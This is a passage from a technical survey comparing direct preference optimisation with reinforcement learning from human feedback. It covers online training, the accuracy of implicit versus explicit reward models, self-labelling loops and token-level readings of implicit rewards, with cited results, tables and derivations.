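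Online DPO training often diverged suddenly until Lanchantin and colleagues increased a small constant in the optimizer that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero. In mathematics, keeping the original reference model throughout training, instead of replacing it along with the generating copy, could make responses collapse to a very short length. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, so the balance between the two losses might differ for other models.

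These results seem to conflict with the failure of iterative DPO on programming problems in 2024. The difference may come from how each team built its preference pairs. When the model wrote no correct program for an APPS problem, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem for which the model didn't produce both a correct and an incorrect response, so their model learned only from answers it could already produce at least occasionally.

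Pan and colleagues tested a half-measure, in which the policy generates only the rejected responses and the chosen ones stay fixed. On UltraFeedback, this gave a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, hardly better than the 35.8% from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The mathematics explains why. While the margins are small, every pair has a gradient weight of about one half, and the average push on responses that the policy generates itself is

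$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The updates that lower the probability of responses cancel out on average, leaving only those that raise the probability of the chosen responses, which is supervised fine-tuning. The policy can learn from new responses which of its own answers are better only if something judges them.

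A choice between two answers may not be the best form for that judgement. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each new response, then trained the policy by supervised fine-tuning with more weight on high-scoring responses. Their method outperformed both online AI feedback and online RLHF baselines, and the scores agreed with human judgements more often than the AI's preferences between two answers did. This result also suggests that new, well-judged responses matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

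Generation and training can run at the same time if training can use responses that are a few steps old. Noukhovitch and colleagues studied this in 2024 as asynchronous RLHF. One group of GPUs generates responses with a slightly old copy of the policy while another group trains on the previous batch. If generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, running them at the same time reduces the time per batch from 100 seconds to 60.

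The Tülu 3 team used this arrangement for PPO and always trained on the second-latest batch to keep the delay constant throughout a run. PPO can correct for slightly old responses, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that in practice it usually makes only a few updates before it needs new responses. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which model generated the responses, and in mathematics it tolerated a delay of 100 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test GRPO with old responses, so it is unclear how much delay it can tolerate.

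### How developers combine the two methods

Many developers use both methods, at different stages. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on general preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Because DPO runs took relatively little compute, the team could try many combinations of data. With DPO, their best mix beat the UltraFeedback dataset by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one.

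The final stage of reinforcement learning had a narrow effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6% and on MATH, a harder set of problems, from 42.0% to 43.7%. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average rose by 0.1.

DPO also prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Training could reach the same reward on GSM8K from either the fine-tuned model or the DPO model, but the run from the DPO model stayed closer to its starting point. Stronger starting models usually did better on test questions. Using the program's verdicts alone worked better than adding a reward model's scores to them.

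Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, were still trained on synthetic preference pairs with direct alignment methods such as DPO. According to Lambert, the two teams independently decided to take the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. These pairs don't need a judge to label them, because the larger model's answer is nearly always better.

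This recipe follows delta learning, the idea that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. But when Pan and colleagues widened the gap in quality and kept the chosen responses the same, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The Qwen pairs can't settle the disagreement, because they have both a large gap and chosen responses from a strong model.

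The recipe also departs from earlier practice by using pairs from two outside models. These are cheaper and simpler to produce, but they lack the benefit of including responses from the model being trained. Tülu 3 had included such responses, and its tests showed that this improved DPO. When Pan and colleagues replaced just 10% of their data with pairs that included the model's own responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poorer chosen responses, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

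Reasoning models rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained its R1 model with GRPO, using programs to check the answers to mathematics and coding problems. An early version trained only this way reasoned well but wrote poorly, and sometimes mixed languages within a response. DeepSeek therefore added later stages of supervised fine-tuning and preference training to improve the writing. Tülu 3 used the reverse order, with preference training before reinforcement learning.

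Lambert still recommends that most practitioners begin with DPO or a similar method, because it is simple and makes new data easy to test. He expects developers to shift back towards reinforcement learning, including for human preferences, as they improve the software they built for reasoning models. A team that already runs this software can generate responses during training, so it gains less from DPO's simplicity.

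## How accurately the implicit reward ranks answers

DPO's third claimed advantage is that the trained policy also serves as a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can express any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, but a reward learned from a limited number of pairs may still rank new pairs incorrectly. Researchers therefore measure preference accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing scores 50%.

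The comparison between an implicit reward and an explicit reward model can be unusually well controlled, because both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. They then differ only in the last step of the calculation. An explicit reward model takes the network's internal state after processing the whole response, called the hidden representation, and combines its thousands of numbers into one score. An implicit reward adds up how much training has changed the log-probability of each token in the response.

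### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The first systematic comparison came from Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward from three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets (UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena). They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, their results come to:

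| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| From other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

The implicit reward and the explicit reward model ranked answers about equally well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model had the higher average accuracy in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points.

Other datasets differ from the training data in several ways, so Lin and colleagues added two narrower tests with the smallest model. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, which changes the prompts. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had different models write the responses, and GPT-4 labelled the pairs. The explicit model did better in both. Across all five settings (three training datasets and two narrower tests), the implicit reward was less accurate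 than the explicit model by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

On the other datasets, the explicit model was only about 16 points more accurate than guessing, so the implicit reward's three-point shortfall was roughly a sixth of that margin.

The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate than the explicit reward model. When the smallest model was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was ahead by about one percentage point on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. When it was trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward was about 5 points less accurate than the explicit model on Nectar. Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward loses the most accuracy when both the prompts and the responses differ a lot from the training data.

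### DPO models on reward-model benchmarks

Anyone with a DPO model and its reference model can use the pair to score answers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) did this with many public chat models. Each prompt in the benchmark has a better and a worse answer, and the difference is usually something a person can verify, such as a bug or a factual error. The study tested more than 80 models of various kinds.

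Explicit reward models ranked highest. The best scored 89.0, while the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, trained with DPO, scored 76.1. The gap was wider on the test sets of older human preference datasets, where the leading explicit models scored about 75% and Tülu 2 only 52.8%. Some explicit models had been trained on the matching training sets, but the Starling reward models had not, and the larger one still scored 71.4%. These models differ in training data and size, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the reward's form, but it does show that a good chat model trained with DPO can predict human preferences poorly.

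Computing the implicit reward requires the exact reference model, which developers don't always publish or even identify. For RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the policy's probability alone, and the accuracy of 14 DPO models fell by 4.5 to 18 points. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

Raw probability ranks responses poorly because it mostly reflects their length and how common their words are. Suppose a good long answer has a log-probability of −300 under the reference model and a bad short one has −40. If training raises the first by 5 and lowers the second by 5, the log-ratios rank them correctly, but the bad answer's raw log-probability is still higher by 250. Using the wrong reference model causes a similar error, because the ratio then includes every difference between two unrelated models. Even with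 the right reference model, scoring requires a forward pass through two networks, which takes twice as much computation as using an explicit reward model of the same size.

A second benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), gave the opposite ranking. In most of its pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward could not score well by favouring the stronger writer. The benchmark also varied length and formatting independently of correctness. The paper compared explicit reward models and DPO policies that Ivison and colleagues had trained on the same four datasets.

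| Training data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward | Policy probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward scored higher than the explicit one in all four comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points. Liu and colleagues credit the reference model, because the implicit reward scored lower than the explicit one without it. That shows the implicit reward needs the reference model to do better, but it doesn't explain why it outperforms an explicit model that doesn't use one. All four comparisons also used the same 13-billion-parameter base model.

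Newer explicit reward models rank answers much more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well rewards adapt to diverse preferences, the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while two explicit reward models of the same size and Llama generation ranked 64.7% and 68.0% correctly. When the task was to pick the best of several answers, the DPO model was right 31.1% of the time and the explicit models 42.1% and 46.6%. The explicit models were trained on different data, which probably accounts for much of the gap, but a team choosing a ready-made scorer would still do better with one of them.

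### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Lin and colleagues found a gap but did not explain it. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced it to how a training step on one pair changes the rewards of other responses. To keep the mathematics manageable, they held the hidden representations fixed and let training change only the final layer.

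For an explicit reward model, a step on a pair with hidden representations $h_w$ (chosen) and $h_l$ (rejected) changes the reward of any other response, with representation $h$, in proportion to

$$h\cdot(h_w - h_l).$$

The words of that other response matter only through $h$. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so a response that means the same as the chosen one gains reward even if the two share no words.

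Suppose an explicit reward model is learning to prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No". Its representations have a single coordinate for agreement, with Yes at 1, No at −1, Sure at 0.9 and Never at −0.8. Then $h_w - h_l = 2$, and a training step on this pair raises the reward of Sure by 1.8 times the step size and lowers that of Never by 1.6 times the step size. The model therefore learns to rank Sure above Never without training on that pair.

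Training on Yes and No does not help the implicit reward rank Sure and Never. The model's final layer keeps a separate vector for each token, and a DPO step on Yes and No changes only those two vectors. The scores of Sure and Never before the softmax stay the same. Their probabilities may change, because all probabilities must sum to one, but they change by the same factor, so the two implicit rewards remain equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any training set of one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on tokens absent from the set. An explicit reward model can rank those tokens correctly if its representations are well organised.

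With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guess. The effect of training on one response's reward is then a sum over every pairing of a token $a$ in the new response with a token $b$ in the training response. Each pairing counts according to how similar the hidden representations are just before the two tokens, multiplied by the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

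where $p$ and $q$ are the policy's next-token probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Pairings with the chosen response enter the sum with a plus sign, and those with the rejected response with a minus sign.

For example, the policy might give "glad" and "happy" a probability of 0.5 each at two positions, one in each response. If both responses contain "glad" there, the coefficient is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and raising the reward of one response also raises the reward of the other. If one contains "happy" instead, the coefficient is −0.5 and the other response's reward falls. Words that could replace each other compete for the same probability, so DPO can lower the reward of a good answer because the answer uses a synonym.

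(The earlier explanation of likelihood displacement made the opposite simplification, with fixed token vectors and a changing internal state. Real training changes both, so experiments have to show which effects survive.)

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that express agreement, which were always the chosen ones, and four that express disagreement. They trained four small models on these responses, then paraphrased the responses and tested the models again.

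| Responses | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 1.00 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 means that the implicit reward ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order almost every time, as one would expect if synonyms compete. The test is extreme, though, because the training set had only eight responses, and a model could fit them by memorising phrases. A real preference dataset contains many ways of saying similar things.

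In the more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on UltraFeedback. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, which changed the wording but not the meaning. To change the domain, they used mathematics and programming problems. They repeated the experiment with RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions, as the training data. This time they used a different set of mathematics problems for the change of wording, and general chat and programming for the change of domain.

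| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed domain | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Changed domain | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The mathematics results strongly support the theory. Both rewards ranked familiar solutions almost perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance on differently written ones. The UltraFeedback results are less clear. The explicit model was more accurate on reworded answers, but rewording reduced its accuracy more, by 8.7 points against 4.4 for the implicit reward. Most of its lead on reworded answers was already present on the ordinary test set. Razin and colleagues argue that even ordinary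 test responses differ from the training ones mainly in wording. However, Lin and colleagues found an average gap of under 2 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with nearly 11 in the study by Razin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues tuned each kind of reward separately and trained the implicit one for twice as long, which might explain part of the difference.

The implicit reward's advantage on changed domains is also hard to interpret. It was more accurate on mathematics and code than on the kind of data it was trained on, so it may just be better at ranking those pairs. That would fit RM-Bench, where mathematics, code and safety make up three quarters of the score. But when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning problems, which also cover mathematics and code, the explicit model was more accurate, at 83.0% against 71.7%.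 When they trained on Chatbot Arena data instead, the implicit reward was more accurate, at 73.6% against 62.0%. Which reward is more accurate on a new domain evidently depends on the model and the training data, and nobody has yet explained how.

Razin and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the gap. An implicit reward depends on the hidden representations of every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the last token's, so they trained explicit reward models on the representations of all tokens. They also trained implicit rewards without a reference model. Neither factor explained the gap.

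When a reward guides reinforcement learning, the margin between its scores matters as well as its accuracy, because a reward that barely distinguishes between responses produces a small policy gradient and slow learning. After adjusting for scale, explicit rewards also separated the two responses by a wider margin than implicit rewards, 1.01 against 0.81 on UltraFeedback's own test pairs.

### Judging an answer without being able to write it

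A different explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward has to learn a harder task. Its network is also a policy, so it may have to learn to generate good answers in order to identify them. This is the intuition behind the generation-verification argument for RLHF.

Razin and colleagues show that this intuition is wrong. The implicit reward measures how much more likely a response has become, and a response can become much more likely while remaining extremely rare. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if

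$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.7, the factor is $e^7$, or about 1,100. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that does so once in a billion can still have an implicit reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is hard. Each prompt described a network with at least one such route. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid ordering of the points. With Pythia-1B as the starting model, the implicit reward reached an accuracy of 0.993 on new networks, compared with 0.980 for the explicit reward model. The same policy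 generated no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

The experiment rules out the need to generate answers as a general explanation for inaccurate implicit rewards. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out the argument of Swamy and colleagues about the quality of the trained policies. The DPO-trained model was good at checking Hamiltonian cycles but did not learn to find them.

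### Labelling new pairs for further training

The implicit reward can be useful even if it isn't the most accurate one available, because a team that has run DPO already has the policy and reference model needed to compute it. The team can score new responses without paying for labels or training another network. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to continue training. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses to every prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a preference pair. Another round of DPO then trains on these pairs, with the current policy as the new reference model.

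It may seem odd that a model can improve by grading itself. Suppose the new labels follow the implicit reward's preferences exactly, $\beta$ stays the same and training reaches the optimum. If $\pi_1$ is the policy after the first DPO run, the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{\hat r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_1\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2.$$

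The second round repeats the change the first one made, so the two rounds together have the same effect as a single round with half the $\beta$. For example, if the first round doubled the odds of one response over another, the second doubles them again. In this ideal case, self-labelling adds no information about what people want, and it amplifies the first round's mistakes as much as its improvements.

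One such mistake is a preference for length. In the pairs that the plain implicit reward selected, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each character from the reward, and set the penalty so that the average length difference nearly disappeared. They also filled half of each new dataset with pairs from the original dataset. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

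| Further training | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs again | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| New pairs, policy prompted to grade them | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| New pairs, labelled by implicit reward | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The starting models scored 12.7% and 18.2%, so two rounds added 8.0 and 9.4 points. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model rose from 22.3% to 39.1%. The implicit reward also graded answers better than the same model did when prompted to score each answer from 0 to 5.

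Much of the gain depended on the length penalty. In one round on Zephyr with only self-labelled pairs, the win rate rose to 13.3% without the penalty and to 18.9% with it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer length by more than half and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. Longer answers aren't necessarily better, and the penalty adds a correction for this that the implicit reward lacks. Chen and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds, which is unsurprising if each round mostly amplifies the first.

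Lin and colleagues ran a similar loop on Gemma 2B, labelling the new pairs with either the implicit reward or an explicit reward model trained on the same data. Ordinary DPO had brought the model's win rate against GPT-4 to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 11.1% with the implicit reward and 13.9% with the explicit one. The implicit reward's small gain is close to what Chen and colleagues got without a length penalty. The explicit model's gain was nearly four times as large, so a team with the resources to train one should probably use it for labelling.

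Chen and colleagues report one test in which the implicit reward labelled pairs better than explicit reward models did. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on about nine times as many pairs. However, the 500 pairs came from the dataset built for the first round of self-labelling, where each pair consisted of the responses that the implicit reward, after the length penalty, scored furthest apart. This selection favoured the implicit reward, because a reward model is generally more accurate on pairs it scores far apart. By contrast, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that explicit models classified generated responses more accurately than the implicit reward and gave preference probabilities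 closer to the true ones.

Ultra-DPO, a method from He and colleagues, uses both the original labels and the policy's grading of its own responses. Trained on UltraFeedback, it had a length-corrected win rate of 77.9% against the fine-tuned starting model on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 68.7% for DPO and 73.3% for GRPO with an explicit reward model. With half of the human labels in HH-RLHF, it also beat every other method trained on all of them. He and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving at about half the dataset, while the policy's answers kept improving with more data, so self-labelled responses could replace some of the remaining human labels.

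*SAIL* (2026) applies a self-labelling loop to diffusion models, which generate images, and mixes the new pairs with a small initial set of human preferences instead of relying on an external reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the difference between two implicit rewards to choose which existing pairs to train on. It argues that an implicit reward, unlike an explicit one, stays matched to the policy throughout training. However, He et al. warn that an implicit reward may rely on superficial features, which can make its scores of the policy's own responses less reliable. Using it only to choose among existing human-labelled pairs is safer, because a poor score can exclude a good pair but can't reverse its label.

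## Whether the implicit reward explains the policy

People can mean different things when they call the implicit reward interpretable. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues made the modest claim that the policy "represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". This claim describes what the network's probabilities encode, and does not imply that a person who reads the scores will understand the model. Lambert makes the same kind of claim when he says that DPO is "at its core" reward learning.

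A year later, *From $r$ to $Q^*$* made the stronger claim that the implicit reward also has a meaning for each token, and that a DPO model can identify which parts of a response deserve credit or blame. Other papers have repeated this, including *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which cites the earlier paper as evidence that DPO distributes reward to key tokens.

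### Every policy has a reward that fits it

The implicit reward is a weak explanation of a policy because it can never be wrong. Every policy is exactly optimal for its own log-ratio, however it was produced. Adding random noise to a model's weights, for example, would result in a policy that is optimal for a reward favouring whatever the noise made more likely.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, applied the formula to two separately trained models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They asked which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Among one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, a weighted version of the log-ratio ranked "Freedom" highest and "Love" second from the bottom. This usefully describes how the models differ, but nobody produced Llama by training Gemma on that reward.

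The log-ratio measures how much a probability changed between two models, but it doesn't explain the change. Suppose DPO raises the probability that a model opens its answer with "Certainly" from 10% to 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, that token has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times \log 6 \approx 0.18$. The reward would be about 0.18 whether raters liked the politeness, the chosen responses came from a model that often used the word, or the change was a side effect of training on something else.

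Implicit rewards are also easy to misread, because they are only comparable between responses to the same prompt. Suppose good answers have a true reward of 1 and bad ones 0, and DPO finds the exact optimum with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Prompt | Good answers from the reference model | Implicit reward, good answer | Implicit reward, bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.46 | −0.54 |

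The good answers to the two prompts are equally good, but the one to the hard prompt scores much higher because the reference model rarely wrote good answers to that prompt. Only the gap of 1 between good and bad answers is the same for both prompts.

Changing $\beta$ in the formula from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies every implicit reward by five, even though the policy is the same. The choice of reference model matters more. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught a model to refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time, and DPO leaves that rate unchanged, then refusing has an implicit reward of about 0. The reward would be high if it were measured against the original pretrained model. Looking only at the DPO log-ratio could therefore miss behaviour that was firmly established before DPO.

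*Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, sets the reference model's probability to 1 for every response when that model is unavailable. The implicit reward then depends only on how likely the policy is to write the response, so it no longer measures what training changed.

### Reading the reward token by token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. Here is a response of three tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$.

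| Token | Log-ratio | Probability compared with the reference | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 2.7 times higher | 0.10 |
| Second | −4.0 | 55 times lower | −0.40 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.6 times higher | 0.05 |
| **Whole response** | −2.5 | 12 times lower | −0.25 |

The table shows only that training made the second token much less likely to follow the first. That token might be a mistake, or it might be a correct word that lost probability to a synonym.

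The DPO loss does not directly favour assigning the penalty to the token that contains the error. It depends only on the total across a response's tokens, so contributions of −0.08, −0.08 and −0.09 give the same loss as any other three that sum to −0.25. Its derivative with respect to the log-ratio is also the same for every token in a response. If a model learns to single out errors, it must do so by generalising across many pairs. Ordinary words appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so the changes to their probabilities roughly cancel, while training repeatedly lowers the probability of a type of error that appears mainly in rejected responses.

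*From $r$ to $Q^*$* provides a theory of what the token scores would mean after perfect training. If $r_t$ is the true reward for token $t$ and $V_t$ is the value of the text before it, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

The value $V_t$ is the expected reward from the rest of the response. A token's score therefore combines its own reward, $r_t$, with the change it makes to that expected reward. If people judge only finished responses, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, and every earlier score is only the change in expected reward.

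Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, derive a related formula for the running total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The right side averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. The proof uses the fact that the exponential inside the average is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the finished response. Averaging over the reference model's continuations cancels its probabilities for the unwritten part and leaves the policy's, which sum to one, so only the ratio for the text already written remains.

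This is an exponential average of the reward, which gives the best endings extra weight, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. Suppose a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a bad step cuts the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from 50% to 10%. The ordinary average falls by 0.4, but with perfect training at $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the running total falls by only 0.08. A false statement that doesn't affect the final answer would not lower the running total.

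Their formula is also an identity that holds for any two language models, such as Gemma and Llama. It guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the model's final score, but that final score may be wrong.

The experimental evidence in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* is thin, relying mainly on a hand-made summary that inflates the job title and salary in a Reddit post. The scores of the other tokens barely changed, but the DPO team described the result as qualitative and called for a larger study. Replacing the same details with correct but differently worded ones would have been a useful control, since paraphrasing can change implicit rewards substantially.

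The same work also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. In theory, the most probable response under the optimal policy is also the one with the best balance of reward and KL penalty. With five beams, the win rate rose by 10% to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The token probabilities evidently contain some useful information about quality, but people don't need to understand them for the search to work.

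The tokens that seem important also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward as training progressed. The ranking of all tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the final top 20%.

### Finding the first wrong step

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because people can mark exactly where a solution goes wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one normally requires a label for every step. To avoid labelling every step, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. They calculated each step's score from the log-ratios of its tokens.

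They then gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step and picked the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 solutions. The version trained with DPO picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time, averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions. Their own implementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling many continuations, reached 47.8% and needed far more computation.

This is a good result for choosing answers, but a scorer can do that without identifying where the errors are. Removing the reference model from the scores also made almost no difference. Even before this training, choosing by the raw probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave a correct solution 45.8% of the time, compared with about 39% for a single attempt. More than half of the improvement was therefore available from the starting model, which Meta had already trained on preferences but not on these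 labelled solutions.

The scores also gave little indication of how the trained model would behave. As a policy, Llama solved 45.2% of the problems before DPO and only 25.8% afterwards, although its log-ratios had become a good way to identify correct solutions. An engineer who knew that the implicit reward favoured correct mathematics would have expected the model to improve. The two results are compatible because a solution can have a higher implicit reward without having a high probability.

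ProcessBench directly tests whether a scorer can identify the first wrong step in a faulty solution and recognise when a solution has no errors. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so a scorer can't do well by flagging everything. Jia, Fang and colleagues (*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, 2026) and Nikulkov (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026) trained log-ratio scorers to compare with their own methods. None of the scorers in this table learned from human labels for individual steps.

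| Study | Starting model | Log-ratio scorer | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.9 | 37.6 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| Nikulkov | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 44.9 |

Log-ratios can locate some errors, but they miss too many to be reliable. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3, though its size probably accounts for part of its lead over log-ratios. Nikulkov's log-ratio scorer also did worse on harder problems, scoring 72.1 on the grade-school set and 26.7 on the hardest.

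Jia and colleagues blame adding up the step scores, which gives every step equal credit during training whether or not it caused the wrong answer. Their method gives more weight to the steps that seem most likely to be wrong. They chose one of its settings using part of ProcessBench, which may have helped it slightly. In their test of picking the best of several solutions, the log-ratio scorer averaged 49.6%, a little below the 50.2% from taking the most common answer. So Yuan and colleagues' success with this task doesn't carry over to every training set.

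Token scores can still be useful for training. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added them to the usual reward for a correct final answer in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. After 240 steps, the model averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained on the final-answer reward alone.

Cui and colleagues took their scores from a separate scoring network, which they kept updating on the policy's newest solutions, so the scores don't explain a DPO policy in terms of its own log-ratio. When they froze the network, its accuracy at telling correct solutions from wrong ones gradually declined as the policy changed. They measured that accuracy on whole solutions, so the experiment shows that the token scores improved training, but not that they correctly identified which steps were wrong.

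### What an explicit reward model offers instead

An explicit reward model is not very transparent either. It reduces a whole response to one number, and its scores partway through a response are usually meaningless because training uses only the final score. Nikulkov showed this with seven base models by using each reward to judge which of two responses was better, first from the first half of each and then from the full text.

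| Reward | Accuracy halfway | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explicit reward model | 48–60% | 84–94% |
| Implicit reward, trained with a DPO-style loss | 74–80% | 78–84% |
| Explicit model trained for consistent scores | 58–89% | 84–94% |

The implicit reward is much better than an ordinary explicit model at judging unfinished responses, which is the best evidence that its partial scores carry real information. But engineers can train an explicit model to do the same. Nikulkov penalised differences between the intermediate scores and the final one, and between neighbouring scores. On the two largest models, accuracy halfway through a response rose to about 89%, with no loss at the end. In his example, a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score drops sharply at the wrong number. This is again a single example, so it is little evidence of how often such a reading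 would be right.

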